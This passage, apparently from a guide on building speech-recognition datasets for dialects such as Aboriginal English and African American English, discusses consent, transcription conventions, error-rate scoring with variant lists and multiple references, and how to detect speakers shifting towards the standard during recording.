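A speaker who agrees to help a phone understand Aboriginal English may not be agreeing to other uses of their recordings. The same recordings could train a synthetic voice, or software that guesses a speaker's ethnicity from a few words. Heldreth reported that Google has already used classifiers to find African American English in its data. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that an assistant made to "sound Indigenous" could reproduce old patterns of racial servitude.

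Removing names from the transcript doesn't make a voice anonymous, because relatives will recognise it. Many Aboriginal communities avoid the names, images and voices of people who have recently died, so a family may want to withdraw a recording that the speaker was happy to share. Deleting the file stops future use of that copy, but a model already trained on it will retain what it learned unless the developer retrains it without the recording.

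One reply is that no research could go ahead if participants had to foresee every use, so they can instead trust a committee or guardian to judge new requests on their behalf, through a process they have agreed to. This is reasonable if the committee or guardian can refuse requests and participants know who is making the decisions. It works badly with open access, because nobody has to ask permission once the files are public.

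The licence in the Australian project leaves some of this unclear, since Hutchinson's announcement says only that Google may use the data commercially, without listing the uses or an end date. Planners can be more specific at little cost:

- Ask separately about speech recognition, synthetic voices and research, and let people agree to one without the others.
- Give each company a licence for named uses and a fixed period, with a new request for anything else.
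- Keep a record of which recordings went into which model, so that a withdrawal can take effect when the developer next trains it.
- Keep the collection closed for a year or two before deciding on open access, because a closed collection can open later but an open one can't be recalled.

Public recordings raise the same problem. The team studied YouTube videos without contacting the people who made them. It did not copy or republish the videos, and YouTube's terms allow this kind of use, but the makers had no chance to say how they felt about it. Relying on a platform's terms would be much harder to defend as culturally safe for training data, where the recordings shape a commercial product.

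### Does an unsafe session make people shift?

Hutchinson and colleagues give a moral reason for cultural safety, that a project should not harm people who lend it their voices, and a technical one, that unsafe sessions may make speakers shift how they speak. The paper cites no study for the technical claim. The moral reason would stand without it, but the claim matters to a planner deciding how much of a limited budget to spend on safety rather than on more hours of speech.

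The interviewer studies support it indirectly. Black teenagers in California shifted towards standard English with white strangers, and the adults Baugh studied did so with people they didn't know. Most adult speakers of Aboriginal English are used to switching at work or at the doctor's, and a recording session run by a university could easily feel similar.

However, those studies varied the listener, not the speaker's sense of safety. Speakers can feel unsafe with someone they know, such as a cousin who repeats everything, and safe with a stranger if they believe the promises about deletion and privacy. They may also speak standard English with a stranger to be understood, without feeling threatened. In that case, better privacy terms would not lead them to use their dialect, though a partner who spoke it might.

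People who feel unsafe may also react without changing their variety, by giving short answers, sticking to harmless subjects or staying away. This would reduce the amount and range of speech collected but leave its dialect features intact, so a planner who looked only for standard grammar would miss the harm.

The acrolectal speech in the Yarning Corpus doesn't settle the question either, because the speakers may normally talk that way in Perth, or they may have shifted towards the standard in front of a university linguist and a camera. Katharina Froedrich, a doctoral student at the Language Lab, is studying how Aboriginal English in the Pilbara varies with context, topic and the person addressed. Her work could at least show how far speakers there shift.

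A direct test would have to vary safety and hold everything else constant. Researchers can't ethically make a session unsafe on purpose, but they could start from ordinary good practice and add to it. Each speaker would record twice, with the same fieldworker, in the same room and with similar prompts. The usual terms would apply to both sessions, but in one the speaker could also listen to the recording and delete any part before anyone else heard it. Half the speakers would have this option in their first session and half in their second, because people may be more relaxed the second time regardless of the terms.

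Someone outside the team would then ask the speakers how safe each session felt, and transcribers who didn't know which session was which would count several dialect features. If the extra control made people feel safer and also raised the rates of those features, the technical claim would have direct support. If people felt safer but spoke the same way, the extra control would still have benefited them, but planners who wanted more dialect features would do better to consider changing the conversation partner or the topic. The transcribers could count features only in what the speakers kept, so the researchers should also record how many minutes each person deleted. Otherwise, someone who deleted their most relaxed ten minutes could seem to have spoken more formally in the safer session.

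## Transcribing and scoring speech that has no standard spelling

Natural speech can lose its value as training data when someone transcribes it. If a speaker says "They walking too fast" and the transcriber writes "They are walking too fast", the recogniser learns the transcriber's grammar, even though the recording preserves the speaker's.

### How a transcript changes what the recogniser writes

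If transcribers add "are" in this way in enough of the training transcripts, the recogniser learns to write it even when the speaker doesn't say it. Scoring depends on the transcript too. The table shows the WER (errors divided by words in the reference) for two possible outputs.

| Output | Reference: "They walking too fast" | Reference: "They are walking too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| They walking too fast | 0% | 20% (one deletion in five words) |
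| They are walking too fast | 25% (one insertion in four words) | 0% |

A team that standardises its training and test transcripts will give a perfect score to a recogniser that standardises speakers' grammar, and a lower score to one that transcribes it as spoken.

*What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) found that recognisers learn even small transcription habits from their training data. Sudanese Arabic has no standard spelling. The transcribers of its main open collection wrote the word for "and" separately, while those of a second collection mostly attached it to the next word. Three recognisers trained on the first collection also wrote the word separately, which alone added 4.9 to 5.9 points to their WER on the second. For versions of Whisper without this training, the difference added less than a point. Whisper had also been replacing some Sudanese forms with standard Arabic ones, and further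 training on the first collection corrected this.

### Word-for-word or standardised?

A word-for-word transcript keeps the speaker's words and grammar but usually not the pronunciation. In CORAAL, the collection of African American English (AAE) interviews, transcribers leave out an "are" that the speaker left out, but they write "test" when the speaker says "tes". Grammar and pronunciation can be hard to tell apart. In "He guess wrong", the speaker may not be marking the past tense, or may have dropped the final sound of "guessed". According to Mojarad and Tang, CORAAL's transcribers use the standard spelling when they can't tell, so even a careful word-for-word transcript leans slightly towards standard English.

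The right choice depends on who or what will read the transcript. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish transcripts for software from transcripts for people. Software that carries out a voice command converts the words into a structured request, such as a search query, and discards most of the wording. Standardised text is fine for this if it preserves the meaning, which takes care. "She walk home" could mean "She walks home" or "She walked home", and a transcriber who guesses wrong changes the meaning.

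A message to family is different because the speaker's wording is part of what it communicates. A cousin who reads "They are walking too fast" may wonder why the sender has become so formal. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that standardising removes some of the ways people express who they are, and that this matters most in informal speech.

The case for standardised text is strongest when strangers will read it. Someone who doesn't know Aboriginal English may struggle with word-for-word captions, and listening to the video may not help. Speakers may also prefer the standard, since it is usually what they learned to read at school. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that people may feel shame or embarrassment if their speech appears word for word where readers expect mainstream written English. For example, a health worker who dictates a report might not want colleagues to see "never done nothing"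 in it.

Standard spelling can also put people off. Markl, Wallington and colleagues (2023, *Automatic transcription and (de)standardisation*) worked on a tool for transcribing voice messages in Langa, a mostly isiXhosa-speaking township in Cape Town. Missionaries wrote the first isiXhosa dictionaries and grammars, and many residents find today's official spelling alien. Markl and colleagues fear that a recogniser using this spelling would bring the official norm into private messages and lead people to adapt their own language to it. They didn't test this, but the concern is reasonable because people already change their speech for devices.

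The best figures on what speakers want come from *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Of these, 61% liked the idea of software that turns spoken dialect into written Standard German and 58% liked the idea of software that writes the dialect, so many must have wanted both. About half said that their dialect was only for speaking, yet two thirds wrote it at least occasionally and 63% found it easy to read. The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect, so the survey probably overstates enthusiasm for written dialect. German dialects also have high prestige in places such as Switzerland, so speakers of more stigmatised varieties may answer differently.

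These divided preferences are a reason to give users a setting. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), a study of Black Americans' views, recommends letting people switch to AAE on demand, including in speech recognition. Developers need both kinds of transcript to offer this. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) provides both. Its transcriber, a native speaker of a Bavarian dialect, needed five to eight minutes for each minute of dialect audio.

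A project that can produce only one transcript should make it word-for-word. Someone who knows the variety can write a standard version from it later. Recovering a word-for-word transcript from a standard one requires listening to all the recordings again, because nobody can tell from "They are walking" whether the speaker said "are".

### The guidelines for Aboriginal English

Hutchinson and colleagues used their YouTube videos to write a first set of rules for transcribers, and they expect to add more with the community's input as new cases turn up. They give two examples:

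- Write words borrowed from pidgin and ancestral languages as spoken, and include an English translation.
- Include the tags that speakers add to an utterance, such as "unna" and "inni", which work much like "isn't it?".

Under the first rule, the transcriber keeps "dardy" and gives "good" as its translation. The translation should go in a separate field, because if it were in the training text, the recogniser would learn to write words that nobody had said. The second rule protects words that a transcriber could easily mistake for hesitation noises and leave out.

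Neither example covers grammar, and a planner shouldn't leave decisions about it to the transcribers. The guidelines should require transcribers to keep double negatives and double subjects ("My niece, she did it"), and never to add a verb or ending they can't hear.

### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) showed how much transcripts depend on such instructions. It compared six transcripts of 27 CORAAL files, about ten hours of AAE. Linguists familiar with AAE had made the original. The researchers ordered two more from the transcription company Rev, one of them with the speakers' accent marked as "Other African American", and a fourth from the company Amberscript. Rev's speech recogniser and Whisper produced the last two.

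The researchers scored the human transcripts against each other, treating one as the reference and the other as a recogniser's output. The WER between two professional transcripts ranged from about 10%, for the two from Rev, to about 20%, for the original and Amberscript's version. The recognisers' scores changed by about 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. When recognisers are tested on separate collections, a difference of that size between their scores may therefore have nothing to do with the recognisers.

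Heuser and colleagues then looked for three causes of these differences. Fillers, restarts and repetitions explained the most, followed by grammar that distinguishes AAE from standard English. Contractions and short forms such as "gonna" explained very few. Together, the three causes explained just under 30% of the differences, so mishearings, typing errors and other choices must account for much of the rest. Grammar probably explains more than the researchers measured, because they couldn't write an automatic test for every AAE feature.

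Rev's recogniser produced transcripts most like those of Rev's human transcribers, whose work it was trained on. Pairs that included a Rev transcript also tended to have a larger share of grammatical differences than other pairs. Heuser and colleagues suspect this is because Rev tells its transcribers, in its style guide, to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who learned at school that "They walking" is an error may add "are", while one who knows AAE may leave the sentence alone, and both can say they followed the guide. This explanation is plausible but untested. The figures are shares of each pair's differences, so two transcripts that differ little overall can have a high share of grammatical differences but few of them.

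Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on AAE with newer recognisers. Later work has focused on how to score a recogniser when transcribers disagree.

### Why character error rate doesn't solve the spelling problem

WER counts any difference in spelling as a whole wrong word. The Aboriginal people of the Sydney region accept both "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" as spellings of their name, but if the reference has one and the recogniser outputs the other, that counts as an error. The same happens with "Black" and "Blak", a spelling that some Indigenous people use deliberately.

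One alternative is the character error rate (CER), which divides the number of substituted, deleted and inserted characters by the number of characters in the reference transcript. Transcribing "Gadigal" as "Cadigal" gets one letter in seven wrong, a CER of 14%, whereas word error rate counts the whole word as wrong.

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that CER penalises serious mistakes just as lightly. Writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" is also one error in seven characters, so it gets the same 14%, even though these are unrelated Aboriginal languages whose homelands lie thousands of kilometres apart. CER measures how similar two spellings are, and only someone who knows the names can tell which differences matter.

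CER is still worth reporting next to WER. In Hamed's tests, Whisper large-v3 and a much smaller Whisper model trained on Sudanese speech had about the same WER, but the smaller model had a CER of 27%, compared with 34% for large-v3. Its wrong words were closer to the right ones, so a reader might be able to guess more of them.

### Several references for one recording

A more direct remedy is to have several people transcribe the same speech and accept any of their versions. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017) describes an Arabic competition whose organisers did this for Egyptian speech with four transcribers, who disagreed on about 13% of words. The baseline recogniser's WER averaged 63.2% against a single transcript and fell to 58.0% when the scoring program accepted a word that appeared in any of the four.

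Rev's researchers followed up the AAE study with this method. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024), they used 16 hours of American podcasts with two human transcripts, one verbatim and one lightly edited for readability. The procedure has three steps:

1. Line up the two transcripts word by word.
2. Where they agree, keep one path. Where they disagree, split the path and keep both versions.
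3. Compare the recogniser's output with the paths and use the one that gives the fewest errors.

| Recogniser | WER, verbatim reference | WER, edited reference | WER, both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim setting | 8.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Rev, edited setting | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

When output is scored against a single reference transcript, Rev's two settings swap first and last place depending on which transcript is used. When both transcripts are used, all three recognisers score almost the same. Rev's own transcribers made the references, which may slightly favour its recogniser.

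If the path splits between two transcripts and the program can choose again at every word, it can start a phrase from one transcript and finish it from the other, creating a sentence that nobody would say. McNamara and colleagues reduced this problem by making the program follow a single transcript through each stretch where the two disagree.

The method carries a bigger risk with dialect speech. If one reference has "They walking too fast" and the other has "They are walking too fast", the recogniser scores 0% error for producing either one. That suits voice commands, but for family messages the test can no longer detect when the recogniser corrects the speaker's grammar, which is the error planners most need to find. A test for family messages should use only word-for-word references, so that transcribers may differ over spelling or what they heard, but not over whether to correct the speaker.

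Planners who need both kinds of output can score each separately. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 recognisers on stuttered speech against two references, one with every repetition and one with only the intended words. The best recogniser on the first reference, with a WER of 17%, came fifth on the second. Recognisers whose decoders rely on the preceding text tended to do better at the intended words, while those that rely more on the sound tended to keep the repetitions. A similar split might appear with dialect grammar, because a decoder that changes "I I want" to "I want" could also change "They walking" to "They are walking". However, stuttering is not a dialect, and the study didn't test this.

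### Lists of accepted variants

Producing several complete transcripts of the same speech is expensive, and four transcribers may still miss an accepted spelling. A variant list instead stores the alternative spellings of each word. *WERd* (2017) extracted 11 million pairs of spelling variants from Arabic tweets. Few communities that rarely write their variety could supply that much text.

In newer projects, people check suggestions made by software. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, had a large language model propose variants for test sentences in 22 languages, which native speakers then corrected. Correcting them took 1.2 minutes per utterance, compared with 2.4 for writing a new transcript. Accepting the variants lowered the best recogniser's WER by 6.3 points on average. It also cut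 that recogniser's lead over Google's Gemini from 18.1 points to 11.5, so more than a third of the apparent lead had come from spelling.

A language model can also invent spellings that nobody uses, and that risk is probably higher for a variety with little written text. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a later test collection in the same languages, took its suggestions from the outputs of several recognisers, and 133 annotators checked them. The final lists average 1.5 accepted forms per word. With dialect speech, the annotators would have to watch for mistakes that the recognisers share. If every recogniser adds "are" to "They walking", the addition will look like a popular variant.

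Scoring with a list works much like ordinary WER. The program lines up the output with the reference, but counts a word as correct if it matches any accepted form at that position. In an invented example, the ten-word reference is "My niece, she sang Nyungar at that Blak festival, unna." and the recogniser's output is "My niece sang Noongar at that Black festival, unna." On the list, "Nyungar", "Noongar" and "Nyoongar" count as the same word, and so do "Blak" and "Black".

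| Word in the reference | Output | With one spelling | With the variant list |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | left out | Deletion | Deletion |
| Nyungar | Noongar | Substitution | Correct |
| Blak | Black | Substitution | Correct |
| The other seven words | the same | Correct | Correct |
| WER | | 3 / 10 = 30% | 1 / 10 = 10% |

The recogniser removed the double subject, and this remaining error is the one that matters for a word-for-word transcript. The result also depends on who wrote the list. "Blak" and "Black" sound alike, so the audio doesn't show which one the speaker would write. But if the community decides that "Black" loses something the speaker meant, they remove that pair from the list and the WER is 20%.

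Hutchinson and colleagues plan to build a list like this for Aboriginal English. It should accept "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" but never "Kukatj" for "Kukatja". A scoring list also doesn't determine which spelling the recogniser should write. Some families prefer "Noongar" and others "Nyungar", and a user may reasonably want the spelling their own family uses.

### Judgement by community members

Markl and colleagues object to ordinary scoring's assumption that each recording has one correct "gold standard" transcript. They asked five residents of Langa to compare transcripts that other residents had made of the same recordings. For most examples, the five didn't agree on which transcript was best.

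The participants disagreed about how to spell words and about whether a transcript should record speech or correct it. When one speaker shortened "kengoku" to "kengok", one participant wanted the short form because that was what the speaker said, while others called it incorrect because a letter was missing. In "fori fourteen", the speaker had added an isiXhosa vowel to the English word "for". One participant considered this completely correct, and another hesitated because "fori" is not a word in isiXhosa. A list can include both forms of a word, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement about what a transcript is for.

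Judges can also spot valid output that differs from the reference. The German dataset includes sentences in which the dialect puts an article before a person's name and Standard German doesn't. In these places, 10% of Whisper's words matched the Standard German reference, 77% were different but valid, and 13% were errors. Ordinary WER would have counted the valid differences as mistakes.

However, the instructions given to judges can change the result. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) used a language model to judge dialect transcripts during development and people for the final assessment. The new recogniser came a point behind a competitor, FunASR Flash, when the judges accepted any wording that kept the meaning, but came ahead of it under a stricter criterion.

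Planners should therefore ask people from the region who know the variety to listen to a recording, read the output, and judge separately whether it keeps the meaning, whether it keeps the speaker's words, and whether they would send it under their own name. The last question would also reveal embarrassment, which error rates don't measure. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise plan to interview Aboriginal community members about how much exact wording matters to them compared with other things.

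People can't judge every new version of a recogniser, so the planners still need an automatic score. The judges can decide which variants go on the list, and the scoring program can use it until the next round of judging. Where the judges disagree about a variant, the planners should report the score with the variant accepted and with it rejected, as with the 10% and 20% for "Blak". Five people are too few to establish what a community accepts, and Markl and colleagues suggest using online surveys or transcription apps to reach more.

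## Checking a finished collection before it is used

### Hours and speakers in each cell

Once the transcripts are finished, the team can compare the hours it collected with the hours planned in its coverage table. Only the participants' own speech should count. *Toward Conversational Hungarian Speech Recognition* (Gedeon, Barta and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 177 hours from 293 participants. About 36% of it is the speech of seven people who led the sessions or acted as conversation partners. On average, each of the seven contributed roughly nine hours and each participant 23 minutes.

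In the Hungarian case this did no visible harm. The recogniser did worse without the seven, perhaps only because it had less training data. In a dialect collection, though, the fieldworkers may speak closer to the standard than the participants, and a third of the speech in a cell labelled "heavier, remote north" could come from them.

Cells with the same number of hours can have very different numbers of speakers. *Swivuriso*, a South African collection by Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), has about 500 hours each of isiZulu and Xitsonga, but the isiZulu comes from 482 people and the Xitsonga from 198. The public Tshivenda test set has five speakers, so one unusual voice could change the result considerably.

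Even a count of speakers can make a cell look more varied than it is if one person did most of the talking. A simple correction is to divide 1 by the sum of the speakers' squared shares of the hours. Suppose a cell has ten hours from ten people, but one talked for 5.5 hours and the other nine for half an hour each. The squared shares add up to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and 1 / 0.325 is about 3, so for training purposes the cell is closer to having three equal speakers than ten.

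Even a good plan will leave some demographic cells short of their targets. CORAAL's plan for its Washington interviews with AAE speakers had four age groups by three social classes, with equal numbers of women and men in each cell. Kendall (2019), in *New Perspectives on African American Language Through Public Corpora*, explains that the cells filled unevenly because the older interviews came from a 1960s study with different sampling goals and recruiting for the newer ones was hard. A planner in the same position should publish the shortfall for each cell.

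As with the Irish dialects, having hours of speech from every group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. In *Lahjoita puhetta* (2022), a large collection of donated Finnish speech, topics with more training hours had clearly lower word error rates (a correlation of −0.83), but for dialects the relation was weak (−0.27). Both figures rest on a small number of groups. The team can use the hours to check that it followed its plan, but it needs to measure each group's error rate, as in an audit, to find out whether the plan was right.

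### Comparing the same people in two situations

To find out whether people shifted towards the standard, the team asks a random sample of participants from each cell to make a second recording, in which they talk with friends who speak the variety. Annotators then count dialect features in both recordings and compare the densities. The friends have to consent too, and the team can promise to use the second recordings only for counting.

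An Austrian collection is a good model for the second session. *Using Kaldi for Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Austrian German* (Linke, Wepner and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of 38 people in pairs who had known each other for years. Each pair talked for an hour about whatever they liked, with no researcher in the room, and read sentences aloud only afterwards. After five to ten minutes, the speakers seemed to forget they were being recorded. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason to leave out the first ten minutes when counting.

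Density depends partly on topic, so the two recordings should cover similar topics. If the task used pictures of fishing, the annotators can look for places where the friends talk about food, sport or outings. They should also compute the rate of a few individual features that had enough opportunities to occur.

Here is an invented result for eight speakers, in dialect features per 100 words.

| Speaker (invented) | Among friends | In the project's task | Retained |
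|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| C | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| D | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| E | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| F | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| G | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| H | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Average | 12 | 5 | 42% |

On average, these people used 12 features per 100 words among friends and 5 in the task, so the task retained 5/12, or 42%, of the density. (Averaging the eight percentages would give 50%, because the lightest speakers, who had little to lose, would then count as much as the heaviest.)

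The spread matters more to a planner than the 42%. The speakers ranged from 5 to 20 among friends, but only from 3 to 7 in the task. Speaker H hardly changed, while A and B, whom the team presumably recruited for their heavy speech, sounded like the lightest speakers in the sample during the task. A recogniser trained on the task recordings would be trained on eight rather similar speakers.

Some of this pattern could arise by chance, because anyone who happened to use a lot of features in one conversation will tend to use fewer in the next, whoever is listening. To see how large this effect is, the team can record a few people twice with friends and compare the two recordings.

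### Why the speaker is the unit

Suppose each of the eight recordings in each situation has 1,000 words. Comparing 8,000 words with 8,000 words would give the drop of 7 features per 100 words a 95% confidence interval of about 6.1 to 7.9. This interval looks more precise than it is because the calculation treats every word as a separate piece of evidence about the community, even though all of speaker A's words are evidence about that one speaker.

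If the team instead takes one drop per speaker (16, 13, 10, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1), the interval runs from 2.4 to 11.6. The shift in this example is still real, but its size is very uncertain, and transcribing another 10,000 words from the same eight people would hardly reduce that uncertainty. Thirty speakers with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 5 to 9. Counting features in ten minutes of speech from each of thirty people is therefore better than counting them in an hour from each of five.

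### Can software do the counting?

Counting features by hand is slow. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave language models 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL transcripts and asked whether five features of AAE grammar occurred in them. Averaged over the five features, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, found 98% of the cases, and 85% of those it reported were correct.

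This is good enough to speed up the work, but a single linguist made the reference labels, and no AAE speaker checked them. The model also only had to detect whether a feature occurred, whereas measuring density requires counting how often it occurred.

False alarms could also make a shift look smaller than it is. Suppose software wrongly adds 2 features per 100 words everywhere. The 12 and 5 in the invented example become 14 and 7, and the retained share rises from 42% to 50%. Annotators should correct the software's output for a sample from both situations and count the false alarms in each. Software that reads transcripts also misses any feature that a transcriber has already corrected.

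Estimating density directly from the sound doesn't require a human transcript, but it is less reliable. The automatic estimates by Johnson and colleagues correlated with hand scores at an average of 0.68 for total density and only 0.39 for grammar alone. They might help a team choose which files to listen to, but they can't measure how far one speaker shifted.

Training software to recognise regional accents and seeing whether it can place the new recordings is a quick check that can fail badly. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 498 German speakers from nine regions who had both read aloud and spoken freely. A classifier built on Whisper's internal measurements scored 0.49 when it was trained on reading and tested on other people's reading. On free speech it scored 0.11,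 the same as guessing among nine regions.

A classifier trained on free speech scored 0.43 on free speech, so those recordings did contain regional information. Matching the length of the recordings didn't close the gap between read and free speech, and sentences shared between speakers explained only part of it. The microphone also mattered. So if software trained on read speech can't identify a speaker's region, the score doesn't reveal whether the speaker shifted how they talk or the software learned cues that hold only for reading.

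### When there is no second recording

Older collections, and new ones that have run out of money, have only one recording of each person. The team can then rely instead on what it knows about the session, especially who was listening. De Timmerman and colleagues did this with CORAAL, keeping only the 48 of its more than 220 interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker.

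The filter removes the sessions in which the Californian studies suggest the most shifting would occur, but it leaves less than a quarter of the interviews. These come from Washington, Atlanta, Valdosta and Rochester, and the speakers' birth years range from 1936 to 1999 instead of 1888 to 2005.

The filter was meant to keep the speech least affected by the interviewer, but it removed all of the recordings from Princeville, whose speech was furthest from the standard among the five places that Johnson and colleagues scored for dialect density. Any selection by session carries this risk, because interviewers who are close to their speakers recruit from their own circles, so choosing their sessions also chooses certain towns, ages and families.

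De Timmerman and colleagues also didn't test whether the 48 interviews have more dialect than the rest, which wasn't their subject. Even in these interviews, 37 of the 100 stretches had none of the five features. This isn't evidence of shifting, because the stretches were short and the five features are all grammatical, but it does show that a team can conclude little from one short clip.

The team can make better use of session information by keeping every recording, labeling it, and comparing densities between close and distant interviewers within the same town and age group. If the difference is large, the team can reserve the close interviews for testing, where natural speech matters most, and train on the rest. This comparison is weaker than recording the same person with both kinds of interviewer, because the two kinds may have interviewed different kinds of people.

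### Signs of trouble

Some patterns in a finished collection should make a team suspicious, although each can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Density rises during a session | The talk moved from facts to stories | Compare early and late talk on the same topic |
| Density is far below published rates for similar speakers | The team counts features more strictly | Score some of the published recordings as well |
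| Density differs more between fieldworkers than between regions | The fieldworkers recruited different people | Have them swap for a few repeat sessions |
| Features occur mainly in asides, such as remarks to a child | There are too few asides to judge | Count asides separately across all sessions |
| One transcriber's files have few features | That person received the lightest speakers | Have someone else transcribe a sample again |

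If the density rises for ten minutes and then levels off, that suggests people relaxed, and the team can discount the opening. If it is still rising when the recording stops, the sessions were too short. A project that collected 20-second answers can't run this check within a single clip, but it can compare each person's first answers with their last.

Published densities are only a rough guide. A density of 0.05 would be normal in Rochester but worryingly low in Princeville. Aboriginal English seems to have no comparable published densities, so a team working on it would have to rely on its own second recordings.

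The last sign in the table concerns the transcribers, not the speakers. The Finnish team noticed that one of its transcribers often wrote the formally correct spelling instead of what people had said. Someone who read only those transcripts might have blamed the recording sessions for the formal language.

### Training two recognisers

All these checks measure speech, but what the planner ultimately wants to know is whether the shift makes recognition worse. The direct test resembles the one for product logs, with the project's task in place of requests to a device:

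1. Take the same speakers' recordings from the project's task and from conversation with friends, with equal hours of actual speech in each set. The microphones and transcription rules should be the same too.
2. Start from one existing recogniser and train one copy on each set, with the same settings. Repeat the training a few times, since results vary from run to run.
3. Test both copies on everyday speech from people who are in neither set, and compute the difference in word error rate for each test speaker.
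4. Test both on careful speech as well, to see what the conversational training costs.

If the copy trained on conversation does clearly better in step 3, the task recordings lacked something the recogniser needs to handle everyday speech. If the two copies do equally well, the shifting did not harm this recogniser, even if it looked large in the feature counts.

No published study appears to have done exactly this for a dialect, partly because material is scarce. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) used spontaneous speech to test recognisers trained on books read aloud, because transcribed spontaneous speech is hard to find in similar amounts. A few studies have done something similar, and their results mostly agree.

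In South Africa, Marivate and colleagues trained one copy of a Whisper model on NCHLT, an older collection of read speech, and another on their own mixture of read and spontaneous speech. The copy trained on NCHLT had a word error rate of 14% on NCHLT and 71% on the mixture. The copy trained on the mixture had error rates of 29% on NCHLT and 24% on the mixture. Someone who tested the first copy only on NCHLT would have thought it was the better one.

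It's harder to say how much of this is due to spontaneous speech, because the two collections also differ in speakers, topics, hours and recording conditions. In the new collection, a recogniser trained on all seven languages had a slightly lower error rate on the spontaneous part (15.8%) than on the read part (18.2%), because some of the scripts taken from websites didn't match what people had said.

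Solberg and Ortiz (2022), in *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus*, started with a recogniser trained on 300 hours of read speech, mostly sentences in one of Norwegian's two written standards. Its word error rate was 48.4% on short talks by people from 12 dialect areas. Further training on roughly 100 hours of largely unscripted debate reduced it to 37.3%. The rate fell from 55.8% to 41.4% for Trøndelag, the worst-recognised area, and from 39.0% to 31.3% for Oslo, the best-recognised.

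Since the hours weren't equal, some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. The study also shows that speech in formal settings isn't always standard. Norwegian has no spoken standard, and politicians use their dialects in parliament. A planner in Jamaica, though, couldn't count on parliamentary debates to supply Patois.

Two smaller results fit the pattern. *Bringing NURC/SP to Digital Life* (2022), a Brazilian study, tested four speech recognisers on five recordings, and the one trained only on prepared speech did worst on all five. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026), which covers a variety of Quechua spoken in Peru, reports that adding spontaneous speech with machine-made transcripts to the training data cut the error rate on spontaneous speech from 13.6% to 3.15%. But that test set was only 16 minutes long, and the training data had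 grown from 36 hours to 66. The recognisers trained with the added data also tended to do worse on speech from outside the collection.

Step 4 is included because training on spontaneous speech can make a recogniser worse at read speech. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026; *WaxalNet*) trained a recogniser further on recordings of people describing pictures in African languages. Its average error rate on read speech in six of those languages rose from 36.7% to 42.0%. An increase like this matters if users will mostly read out account numbers, but is probably acceptable for captioning family videos.

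The Austrian recordings are not ideal for the full test, although the same people talked and read. Their error rates were 48.5% for conversation and 0.4% for reading, but the recogniser's language model had been trained on the test sentences. The speakers also mostly read the same sentences, so equal hours of that reading would contain very few different words. Researchers who want to run the full test have to plan for it by giving each person new material in the task.

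### What to write down

Much of this checking is possible only if somebody documented the circumstances of the recordings. De Timmerman and colleagues could select interviews by how close the interviewer and speaker were because CORAAL lists their relationship, which few public collections do.

The most detailed template for such information comes from Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*. A datasheet is a set of questions that the makers of a dataset answer and publish with it. This one builds on an older general version and on a review of 220 speech datasets, fewer than a tenth of which were balanced for age and gender. The questions that bear most on shifting and coverage are these:

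- Is the speech read, spontaneous or both, and how many hours, speakers and words are there of each type?
- How did the makers define the varieties, and how did they decide who speaks which?
- Do speakers switch between languages or varieties, and do the transcripts mark it?
- What are the topics, and did everyone record in the same kind of setting?
- Did interviewers ask "fair and neutral" questions?
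- Did the speakers agree to the release of information about themselves?

The question about interviewers mainly concerns bias in what they ask. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention CORAAL's use of AAE-speaking interviewers to limit switching, but only as an example there. A team that has tested for shifting should add its own entry. For the invented example, it might read: "Picture task retained 42% of the dialect density found among friends; eight speakers, range 19% to 80%; annotators counted grammar and pronunciation." The entry should also give the interviewer's variety, their relationship to the speaker, who else was present and the order of the tasks.

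Some of these details can identify people. In a small town, "recorded by her cousin in the park" may be enough to identify the speaker. The team can publish broad categories such as "relative", "acquaintance" and "stranger", and share the rest only with researchers the community approves.

### Is talk among friends the real thing?

Many sociolinguists would say that people have more than one authentic way of speaking, but the comparison with friends seems to assume only one. Someone who says "They walking" to a cousin and "They are walking" to a bank clerk is speaking naturally both times. If that person also chooses standard English for machines, recordings full of standard speech represent the speech the recogniser will receive, and a retained share of 42% is not a fault.

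The comparison has to match the collection's intended use. For a bank's telephone line, the team should compare its recordings with calls to strangers. If both contain 5 of the counted features per 100 words, the task has passed. The planners should write down which comparison applies before anyone counts, or they will be tempted to pick the one that makes the collection look good.

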